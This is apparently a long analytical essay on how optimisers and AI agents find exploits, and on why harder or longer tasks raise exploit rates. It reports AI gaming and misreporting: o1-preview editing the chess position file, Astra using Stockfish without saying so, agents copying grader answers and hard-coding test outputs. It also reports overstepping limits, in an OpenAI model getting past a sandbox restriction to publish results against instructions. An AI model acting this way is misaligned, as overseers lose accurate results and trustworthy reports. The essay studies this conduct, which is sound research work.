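Even small problems usually have too many candidates for designers to look through beforehand and check the ones with high scores, so designers have to foresee what those will be. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drawing as many lines as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. There are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of points, and each pair may or may not have a line, so there are 2¹²²⁵ possible drawings, or about 6 × 10³⁶⁸. A computer checking a billion drawings every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10²⁷.

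Results can be predictable even when there are a huge number of candidates. A short proof covering every candidate shows that no permitted drawing has more than 175 lines, so anyone who saw a score of 200 would know that something was wrong. (The best drawing, known since 1960, has exactly 175.) A mathematician could also predict that if the scoring program didn't check for loops of four, the highest score would be 625, for two groups of 25 points with a line from every point in one group to every point in the other. The number of candidates matters most when no such theory is available, which is common with hard problems.

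Without a theory, people think about the few candidates that come to mind, which may be unlike the ones a search would find. Lehman and colleagues describe how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. In the textbook design, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot keeps turning towards the light. Many of the evolved robots reached the light by spinning, and some backed into it. Watson and Ficici found that controllers that made the robot spin took up an extremely large part of the space of possible controllers, while the textbook design needed delicate balance and took up a tiny part. Spinning also worked better at high speeds and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

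Another team wanted a six-legged robot to learn many different gaits, so that it could keep walking with a broken leg. They asked the algorithm for the fastest gait at every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground the whole time, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a perfectly good answer to the question. (Deciding whether a surprising answer is legitimate is a separate problem from foreseeing it.)

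In recent systems, people see even less of what a search covers. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, which has a language model write variations on promising programs, then runs them and keeps those that score best. When AlphaEvolve is used to find new mathematical objects, each program is usually itself a search method that may try millions of candidates in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. People can study the final object, but Georgiev and colleagues say they could not easily interpret the programs that found it. Across 67 problems, the system matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several.

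Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up. Some verifiers checked only an approximate version of a condition, such as being positive, at separate points, even though the condition had to hold everywhere. For example, the function cos(200π*x*) equals 1 whenever *x* is a multiple of 0.01 and −1 halfway between, so a program that checked only those multiples would accept it as positive. Other exploits took advantage of unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the scoring.

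The team included Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, so lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation. Checking a function at many separate points is ordinary practice and usually harmless for the smooth functions that people tend to propose, but it is much less safe when a program tries millions of functions and keeps whichever scores highest. The paper doesn't report how often the system exploited the verifier, but it recommends designing the verifier with great care.

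### Progress in the wrong direction

A measure of progress can't keep a search on a sensible course if the route to the solution begins by leading away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart is the obvious way to free them, but it tightens the trap. You have to push them together first.

Lehman and Stanley tested this idea by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze in a fixed time. They compared three ways of choosing which networks to copy. Goal search favoured networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. Novelty search ignored the exit and favoured networks whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had finished. Random selection gave every network a random score. The other settings were the same. A run succeeded if any robot finished within five units of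 the exit.

| Maze | Goal search | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 3 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 runs | 5 of 100 runs | – |

In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but goal search needed about three times as many attempts on average (56,334 against 18,274). The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit, and the robots in goal search crowded into them. To get out, they would have had to pass through areas with much lower scores. Goal search did no better than random selection, so scoring robots by their distance to the exit didn't help in this maze.

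The maze score had a different fault from the scores in the traffic and insulin simulations. It was highest at the exit, so a robot with the maximum score would have done exactly what the researchers wanted. The score failed only as a guide for the search. Even if a designer checks that the best possible score would mean success, the measure may still stop the search from succeeding.

Novelty search does not work on every problem. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could keep producing new behaviour by wandering into the empty space outside, and few runs found the exit. Someone also has to decide what counts as different and recognise a solution when it appears. *Abandoning Objectives* concludes that some problems are best solved by ignoring the objective, but a later paper, *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023), found that splitting an objective into parts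 and selecting on them separately can also solve misleading problems. Combining everything into one score may therefore be more of a problem than having an objective.

The maze is also better evidence that measures can mislead than that solutions are hard to foresee. Lehman and Stanley designed it to be misleading, and anyone looking at it from above could trace the right path in seconds. Nobody has such an overview of a hard problem, so people judge a solver by whether it seems to be getting closer to a solution. This often works. For example, one problem in Georgiev and colleagues' collection asks for cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than a count of how many touched, because it rewarded near misses.

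When a solution is hard to foresee, supervisors who stop a solver whenever it seems to move away from the goal may block the only successful route. But if they let it continue, they can't easily tell an odd but necessary step from the first step of an exploit.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Finally, a solution is hard to foresee when the solver is better at the task than the people who set it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than its programmers. They could expect it to win without knowing how. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. People who build a program that plays better than they do therefore cannot always predict its exact moves without help from a machine.

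Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a state of mind in which people grow more confident about the outcome of a smarter agent's actions as they grow less confident about predicting each action. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who remarked on how hard it is to write about minds greater than one's own. A smarter agent's unpredictability differs from randomness, because a player who moves at random is also hard to predict but loses.

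*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) treats the point as an impossibility result for AI safety. The argument is sound, but it shows only that a weaker player can't predict every move of a stronger one. The weaker player may still predict most of them, because many positions have only one sensible move. This partial foresight is much less useful in long tasks. If errors were independent, someone who could predict each move with 90 per cent accuracy would have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of predicting a whole game of 40 moves.

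In chess, being unable to predict a strong player's moves hardly matters, because the rules define winning completely and any legal route to checkmate is a good one. When a measure is an incomplete proxy for the goal, people can be confident only that a strong solver will achieve a high score. Whether it will also achieve the goal depends on the route it takes, which they can't predict.

How much people can foresee also depends on what the solver can affect. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't knock the board over. The novice can know this without understanding the program's strategy, because the program can only choose moves. An AI agent that writes and runs code may have no such clear boundary.

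### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company began internal use of a model it had designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points can be the same distance apart. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox (a restricted computing environment), but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

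In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to share the results only within the company, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly. The model spent an hour getting past a restriction that had stopped earlier models, then followed the contest's instructions and published its results. The persistence that led to this breach also made the model useful, as it had found an improvement to the training method that several other participants went on to use.

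OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, probably in part because they were meant for models that gave up sooner. A restriction that has never been bypassed can look secure even if no model has tried for long to bypass it. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a model that tries once will almost always fail, but one that tries 200 times will succeed about 87 per cent of the time. Designers who had watched only the first model would expect the second to fail as well.

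OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. It then restored limited access and reported no serious breaches in the following weeks. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Its account describes selected incidents and gives no rates, so readers can't tell how common such behaviour was. The account is stronger evidence that the behaviour was hard to foresee, because the people who failed to predict it had built the model and were looking for problems.

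### Do AI models follow familiar routes?

Digital evolution begins with random changes, so its strange solutions may not be surprising. Language models, however, learn from human writing. If they mostly solve problems as people do, designers could foresee most of their solutions by asking what a skilled person would try.

Some evidence from mathematics supports this objection. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was best at results within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. In one problem, the system produced a construction identical to a published one across most of the space, although the researchers had not given it that paper. In *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of open problems for testing AI, Epoch AI similarly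 judged in July 2026 that the most impressive AI mathematics so far had applied known techniques.

AI systems have achieved much more since then. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples, which are single cases that prove a general claim false, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share, 21 per cent, in the results on 372 problems that OpenAI released in October. These shares suggest that AI does not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which a machine might do by trying enormous numbers of candidates, without any argument that a mathematician would recognise.

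These figures are evidence against the view that AI searches in ways foreign to humans and finds isolated, odd results by chance. But they are a crude test of whether its methods are familiar, because a general proof can use a completely unexpected approach and a counterexample can come from a standard method.

The individual proofs are more informative, but the evidence from them is mixed. One of the October results was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that another AI-assisted proof settled the following month. According to Leech and colleagues, the October paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari, whom they quote, said that no one had imagined proving so strong an intermediate result without proving the whole hypothesis. Another proof showed that no algorithm can decide,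 for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck on defining the whole numbers within the fractions in a particular way, a step that the AI proof avoids.

The mathematician Roman Sauer was stunned to see where OpenAI's solutions had used a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He knew the trick better than almost anyone, but it had worked on two problems that "could not be farther apart", as he puts it in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The disproof of Erdős's conjecture seems to have been similar. Human researchers adapted its central technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. They could evidently follow the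 technique once they had seen it, but nobody had thought to use it on either problem before.

A solution can be hard to foresee even when every technique in it is familiar. Someone who knew 1,000 techniques could choose five of them in about 8 trillion ways. Most of these combinations would make no sense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to check. If a problem remained open before it was solved, that is a sign that experts had not foreseen the combination that worked.

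The objection does weaken the premise, because designers can often predict the kinds of exploit that a model trained on human work will try, even if they may be unable to predict the exact route. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved program that deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the scoring program gave full marks to every candidate. Anyone who has read about this case can protect the files, and can also guard against exploits involving empty lists, hidden patterns in the test data and numbers too large for the computer to store, which appear in the same collection. Such precautions are most useful for tasks like those where the exploits were found. Even there they have limits, since Krcah had already seen the motionless towers and still did not foresee the toppling poles.

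## Telling an exploit from an unexpected solution

Krcah's toppling poles and Bentley's evolved tables both surprised people, but only Bentley's experiment succeeded. Surprise is a reason to look more closely at a solution, but it is little help in deciding whether to accept it. Mathematicians had worked on one of Erdős's problems for 60 years, and Terence Tao says in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that they had all begun with the same standard moves. A language model took a different route, using a formula well known in related areas. Solving the problem required only a proof, so nobody had reason to object to an unusual one.

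### Three criteria

A solution might count as an exploit because:

1. it breaks an instruction;
2. the person who set the task would reject it once someone explained how it works; or
3. it scores well on the proxy but fails a fuller test of the goal.

These criteria disagree even about familiar cases.

| Case | Breaks an instruction? | Rejected once explained? | Fails a fuller test? |
|---|---|---|---|
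| Sorting program that always returns an empty list | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drugs that suppress extra heartbeats | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's long-running model publishing a real improvement | Yes | Yes | Not if the test covers only the result |
| Bentley's table | No | No | No |

Checking whether a solution broke an instruction is easy, but it would miss most of the classic exploits. The evolved sorting program had no instructions beyond passing its tests, and the boat in CoastRunners broke no rule of the game. The check would also flag some good work, such as that of a courier who delivers a parcel by a different road because the prescribed one is flooded.

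Asking what the task-setter would reject works well for the empty list and the camera lens more than 20 metres thick. It fails for the heart drugs, because most of the experts knew how the drugs worked and were satisfied. The criterion could still work if a proper explanation of the drugs had to include all their consequences, such as the deaths the trial revealed, but it would then need the same evidence as a fuller test.

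The fuller test comes closest to the definition of an exploit, and it catches the heart drugs regardless of what experts thought of them. However, such a test isn't always available, and it is another measure that may leave something out. A test of results alone also ignores how the solver got them. Most employers want their staff to follow the rules as well as produce results, so a full test would have to cover both.

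### The chess experiments

In early 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research told seven language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 per cent of trials. The other five models did not try to cheat unless the researchers gave them hints. In one game it was losing, o1-preview wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces, and Stockfish resigned.

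Critics answered that the prompt was ambiguous. Editing a stored position is cheating in a tournament but ordinary work for a programmer checking that a chess program resigns at the right moment. A model that could not win by normal play, but had access to the computer running the game, might treat the task as a puzzle. Others replied that everyone knows the rules of chess, and that most of the models did not edit the file.

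The second reply is weaker than it looks because the models that left the file alone may have been trained against this kind of behaviour, rather than having read the prompt differently. Palisade's Dmitrii Volkov told TIME that OpenAI had possibly tightened its models' guardrails, since o1-preview had cheated more often in preliminary tests and the newer o1 and o3-mini did not cheat at all. The remark about winning fairly shows that o1-preview's reasoning distinguished a win from a fair win, but the model could have drawn that distinction either to interpret an unclear task or to excuse a trick.

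The three criteria give no firm answer here because each depends on the task's purpose, which the prompt did not state. If the task was to play chess, the tampering broke the rules, most people would reject it, and a rematch on a protected board would expose it. If the task was a puzzle, the tampering passes all three. Asking the task-setters does not help, because they wanted to find out whether models would cheat, and a tampered game gave them that information.

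Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a later chess experiment whose prompt did give a purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told that the test would measure "your ability" to play chess and beat the best chess algorithms, and that only a win would score. Astra had access to a copy of the chess engine Stockfish. It used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned this in its final output.

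Hoang thought that "your ability" might reasonably include the tools at hand, especially for a model trained to use tools. So Hoang linked the phrase to a short definition, under which a test of your own ability measures what you can work out through your own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra read the definition at the start of each of five games, never used the engine, and lost all five. Five games is a small sample, but if Astra had still had a 50 per cent chance of using the engine in each game, it would have gone all five without it only about 3 per cent of the time.

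Hoang then looked for the shortest wording that worked without forbidding engines. Hoang tried 41 versions in three games each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each, because some versions would have done well in the first three by luck. Three definitions that mentioned reasoning led to no engine use in 30 games. A definition reading only "Your own knowledge" left engine use at 3 of 10 games. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" in the prompt, with no separate definition, brought it down to 1 of 10.

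Hoang concludes that this weakens the claim that Astra knowingly broke a rule. That is fair, but the experiment can't show that Astra had misread the original prompt. A clearer instruction might have changed Astra's behaviour even if it had understood the original and was exploiting a gap in it.

Whether using the engine was an exploit also does not depend on what Astra knew. A fuller test counts it as an exploit under either wording, because the 19 wins measured the strength of Stockfish. The five losses were better evidence of how well Astra plays chess, so the definition greatly improved the measurement even though it made the score much worse.

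A reader, Brendan Long, replied to Hoang that a system which needs extremely precise wording is dangerous. Hoang could try many phrasings and see which one worked, but someone using AI for a practical task has to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. The phrase that needs defining is fairly easy to find in a chess test, at least after 20 games with an engine, but the person writing instructions for an unfamiliar task may have no idea which phrase it is.

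### Problems solved as worded

This problem can arise in mathematics even when a proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The check makes the result certain only for the statement as written in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out that people must still make sure this statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove. The two can differ in small ways. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement containing a subtraction may be much easier to prove than the one its writer intended.

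*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports how often an AI system answered the wrong question. In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on 700 Erdős problems that a website listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 answers that it judged potentially correct. Mathematicians could not clearly grade 12 of them. Of the other 200, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 addressed the intended problem. The remaining 50 were valid proofs of a different, often trivial, statement.

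Most of these mismatches arose because some technical terms have more than one accepted meaning and nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions. In other cases the website had miscopied a problem, or Erdős himself had left something out. The website copied problem 75, which concerns infinite networks of points, accurately from one of his papers, but the paper's wording of a stronger version mistakenly omitted a limit on how many points the network may have. Aletheia's solution used a network larger than the intended limit.

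An agent can end up with such a record without looking for loopholes. Suppose that 50 of the 700 problems had an easy unintended reading, and the agent solved all of those plus 2 per cent of the other 650. It would have 63 correct answers, 50 of them to the wrong question. The flawed problems would make up most of its successes, despite being only 7 per cent of the set, because they were easier to solve.

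None of the 50 answers broke an instruction. Erdős died in 1996 and can't say whether he would have rejected them, so other mathematicians have to judge what he meant. According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, had already worked out the most sensible version of some unclear problems. For Feng and colleagues, the longest and hardest step was checking whether the answers were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. They note that formal verification can't help with either task.

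It helps to repair a problem's wording before trying to solve it. Erdős misstated problem 728, and Tao says a version in the intended spirit appeared only a few months before AI solved it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then proved a tightened version, which The Decoder describes as true to the original question.

### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

A more public dispute of this kind concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem gives four versions. A and B require a proof that flows with no outside force always stay smooth. C and D require an example of a flow that breaks down, and allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium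 Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D that uses such a force.

Many specialists had been thinking of a fluid with no outside force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett calls the result a loophole and quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who said that the prize problem was settled but the main problem was not. Three other mathematicians had just proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. The official versions of the problem also made this complaint possible, since version A concerns fluids with no force, version C allows one, and both could have been true at once.

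Other experts saw nothing wrong. Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa led to this method, told Howlett that every known fluid is under some external force. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled". Tao (2026) called the method "one of the major promising approaches" hours before OpenAI's announcement, after two other mathematicians had used it on related equations.

OpenAI gave versions A and B of the problem to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others, and the agents that used a force were working on a version that allowed one. For the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, OpenAI's agents solved the version with no force. Howlett writes that the AI in a sense found and exploited the loophole. If there was a loophole, it had been in the official statement for 26 years, and people had chosen to use it before the agents did.

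The September proof broke no instruction, and the man who wrote the problem welcomed it. It could fail only under a fuller test, and the experts disagreed about what that test should contain. It would fail a test that included the case without a force, which Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved in November with heavy use of AI. They computed an approximate solution that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this strategy as "one of the expected paths".

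A week later, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) showed that the force in the September result can be very small everywhere if the fluid is already moving at the start. This answers the objection to the size of the force, but not the more common complaint that the force has to follow a contrived formula unlike anything in nature.

Some mathematicians also wanted more from a solution than a correct answer to either version. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Equation* explains that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) adds that the prize problems challenge people to develop new structures and methods. Five days before OpenAI's result, Tao (2026) worried about a mostly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".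 By that standard, a proof of the right statement could still fall short. The simplified proof is an early sign that mathematicians can learn from the September result, but nobody could have known that from the result itself on the day it appeared.

### When the task-setter had no view

Asking whether the task-setter would reject a solution assumes that they already have a preference and only need to learn the facts. This is often true. For example, the lens designers' goal gave them good reason to reject the enormous lens before the algorithm produced it, even if they had never thought about one.

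The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows is different, because its designers had no view beforehand on whether walking upside down counted as walking. They could accept it because they wanted a variety of gaits. If the robot had carried a camera on its back, they would probably have ruled this gait out. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, *G(s)* may have no value for such a state until somebody decides. Questioning the designers more carefully beforehand would not have revealed a value, and no proxy could have ranked the state correctly.

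Hidden preferences and missing ones look alike from outside, but a rough test is to have several informed people judge the route separately, without knowing how well it scored. If they agree, the goal probably covered the case already. If they split, as the experts did over the force, it probably didn't, at least not as a goal they all shared. Anyone counting exploits would then need a third category for undecided cases, because otherwise the total would depend on which way the counter leans.

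Judging without the score matters because people who decide afterwards usually know what they stand to gain. A company with a working product has a motive to find its route acceptable, and a solver that describes its route persuasively can influence the verdict. Approval after the fact is therefore another proxy that optimisation can push up. Judges also need to know what the solver did, and Astra's final output never mentioned the engine. They need time to decide before the consequences become permanent, which matters more for a drug that could kill a patient than for a proof that mathematicians can later set aside.

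Once people have decided, the task changes. The original chess prompt did not prohibit using an engine. After Hoang defined "your own ability", letting an engine choose the moves would have broken the instructions and been an exploit by all three criteria.

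## Whether harder problems produce more exploits

GPT-6 Astra's chess wins probably came from the engine. Successes can also come to depend on exploits more gradually. As a problem gets harder, honest solutions become rarer, and if exploits stay as common as before, they make up a growing share of the successes.

Suppose a model makes one attempt at a problem. Let *s* be the chance that it passes the check with an honest solution, and *e* the chance that it passes with an exploit. Otherwise, the attempt fails. The share of passing attempts that are exploits is *e*/(*e* + *s*). In the table, *e* is fixed at 2 per cent while the problem gets harder.

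| Chance of an honest solution (*s*) | Attempts that pass | Exploits among the passes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 3% |
| 10% | 12% | 17% |
| 1% | 3% | 67% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |

The model exploits the check equally often in every row, but the share of passing answers that are correct falls from 97 per cent when *s* is 60 per cent to one third when *s* is 1 per cent.

The calculation uses all three premises. The chance *e* is above zero because the measure is imperfect and nobody foresaw the exploit in time to block it. Optimisation then selects the attempts that pass. When *s* is 1 per cent, a single attempt nearly always fails, which is at least a sign that the problem is too hard for the model. If the model can make up to 100 independent attempts and stops at the first pass, it gets an accepted answer 95 per cent of the time. This removes the sign that the problem is too hard, although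 two thirds of the accepted answers are still exploits.

All this assumes that *e* does not fall as the problem gets harder, but the share of exploits would rise even if *e* fell, as long as it fell by a smaller factor than *s*. If *e* dropped to 0.2 per cent while *s* dropped from 60 to 1 per cent, the share would still rise from 3 to 17 per cent.

Whether the exploit rate *e* falls on harder problems depends on the exploit. Changing a file of expected answers takes the same effort whatever the question, but an exploit that requires much of the real work becomes rarer as honest solutions do. The rate could even rise if a model tries exploits mainly when honest work fails. Suppose it exploits the check in 5 per cent of the cases where it finds no honest solution. Then *e* is 2 per cent when the honest success rate *s* is 60 per cent, but 4.5 per cent when *s* is 10 per cent. Exploits then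 make up 31 per cent of the passes on the harder problem, compared with 17 per cent if *e* had stayed at 2 per cent.

### Training on successful attempts

A verifier that accepts an exploit gives it the same reward as an honest solution, so reinforcement learning strengthens both. In a simplified version, a developer keeps only the attempts that pass and trains the model to imitate them perfectly. Exploits would then rise from 2 to 3 per cent of all attempts on a problem where *s* is 60 per cent, but from 2 to 67 per cent on one where *s* is 1 per cent. Training would not have favoured exploits over honest solutions on the harder problem, since honest solutions would also rise, from 1 to 33 per cent.

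Real training changes a model gradually over many problems, so it matters what carries over from one to the next. The solution to one hard problem may help little with another, but editing the tests works on any problem where the model can access them. Hard problems could therefore teach a model exploits that it later uses on easy ones.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests a related mechanism for science questions where only the final answer earns a reward. A model that cannot derive the answer does better by guessing and checking than by giving up, and a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct derivation. The paper offers this as a conjecture and proposes a controlled training experiment to test it.

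Some training experiments fit the idea. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with hints that gave away the answer. Hints that were harder to use slowed the model down, but in every version it eventually earned almost the maximum reward. The researchers see this as support for their hypothesis that a model will use a loophole when it is easier to find than the solution. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model imitates given answers. In several settings, exploits were more common among the answers where reinforcement learning earned the higher reward than among all answers.

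Training does not always have this effect. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to study how exploits emerge, as described in *Investigating reward hacking*. The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations of the training method. The models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, measured exploitation rose one-fifth as fast as the reward, and some apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the weak verifier had missed.

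The group then trained larger models directly on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. If *e* starts close to zero, training has hardly any exploits to reinforce, however hard the problems are.

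### Harder versions of the same task

The clearest test of what happens to *e* is to make a task harder without changing the exploits. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* with three games: Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. They hid a solution file in a folder that the model could search, and planted a bug in each game's code. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug let players put a larger disk on a smaller one. They then made the games harder in five steps, by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the tower and shuffling the 15-puzzle more.

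Five models played ten games at each difficulty level. For most models and games, exploits became more common with every increase in difficulty. With only ten games, a single game changes the rate by ten percentage points, but chance is unlikely to produce the same trend across several games and models. Roth and colleagues accept that a model may also open a solution file out of curiosity, but there is no obvious reason why harder games would make it more curious.

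*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made a similar comparison on more realistic work, such as searching server logs, cleaning data and speeding up programs. Thirteen models worked with ordinary software tools in a workspace that also contained shortcuts. In one task, a model had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 noticed a folder meant for the grading program and copied the answers from it in two steps.

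Each task had a standard and a hard version. The hard version had two to ten times the data or other complexity, along with misleading files and tighter time and memory limits, but allowed the same exploits. Successful honest runs typically took 12 steps on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. The table shows the percentage of runs with an exploit.

| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
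| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6 | 9.2 |

The rate rose for all 13 models. This suggests that *e* roughly doubled, so the assumption that *e* stays constant may be too cautious. But the rates do not fit the formula exactly, because Thaman also counts runs that used an exploit and reached the right answer.

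The samples were small, with ten instances of each type of task per model, and Thaman warns against relying on the increase for any single model. Some of the lowest rates are hard to reconcile with such small samples. DeepSeek-V3 has a rate of 0.4 per cent on one type of task, but ten instances of six steps give at most 60 observations, so even one exploit would give a rate of 1.7 per cent. The general direction is therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

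METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 used exploits in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR mentions difficulty as one possible reason, but the model could also read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, and different software connected the model to the tasks.

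METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covering February and March 2026 again found that models which avoid exploits on standard tasks may use them on harder ones, according to Rogero (2026) in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. On an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted exploits about 80 per cent of the time and tried elaborate ways of stealing the grading rubric. Without an easier version of the same tasks for comparison, it is unclear how much of this rate was due to difficulty.

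### Longer tasks

Long tasks give a model more opportunities to use exploits. If it had a constant 2 per cent chance of using one at each step, 13 per cent of seven-step tasks would contain at least one. A higher exploit rate on longer tasks therefore does not prove that the model's behaviour changes.

Thaman joined steps into chains in which each step needed the results of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Opportunities for exploits grow steadily with length, so they do not explain a sudden jump. The models could check their own work up to step four, but at step five the grader used data that they could not see, which Thaman thinks made shortcuts more attractive. If so, the jump was due more to the models' inability to check their work than to the length of the chain. Each model attempted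 only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1 per cent at length five amounts to about five chains out of 65.

Experience within a long session may matter too. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before their first exploit, but after that they nearly always used one again. A test that stopped after one game would have missed most of this behaviour.

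*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger tasks, asking coding agents to build 30 programs, from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the written instructions required. For example, a database might pass separate tests for joining two tables and for grouping results, but fail when a query did both.

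The researchers measured the gap between the share of visible tests and the share of hidden tests that a program passed. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, since some small programs have parts that interact in complicated ways and some large ones split into largely separate parts.

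In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later, the agent produced a 2,900-line table of precomputed outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97 per cent of those and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler and kept the table because the table had the higher visible score.

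Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps came from programs whose features worked separately but not together, including a database that passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call any gap reward hacking, but a program that partly works serves part of the goal. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that visible scores overstate the quality of large programs than that agents use more exploits when writing them.

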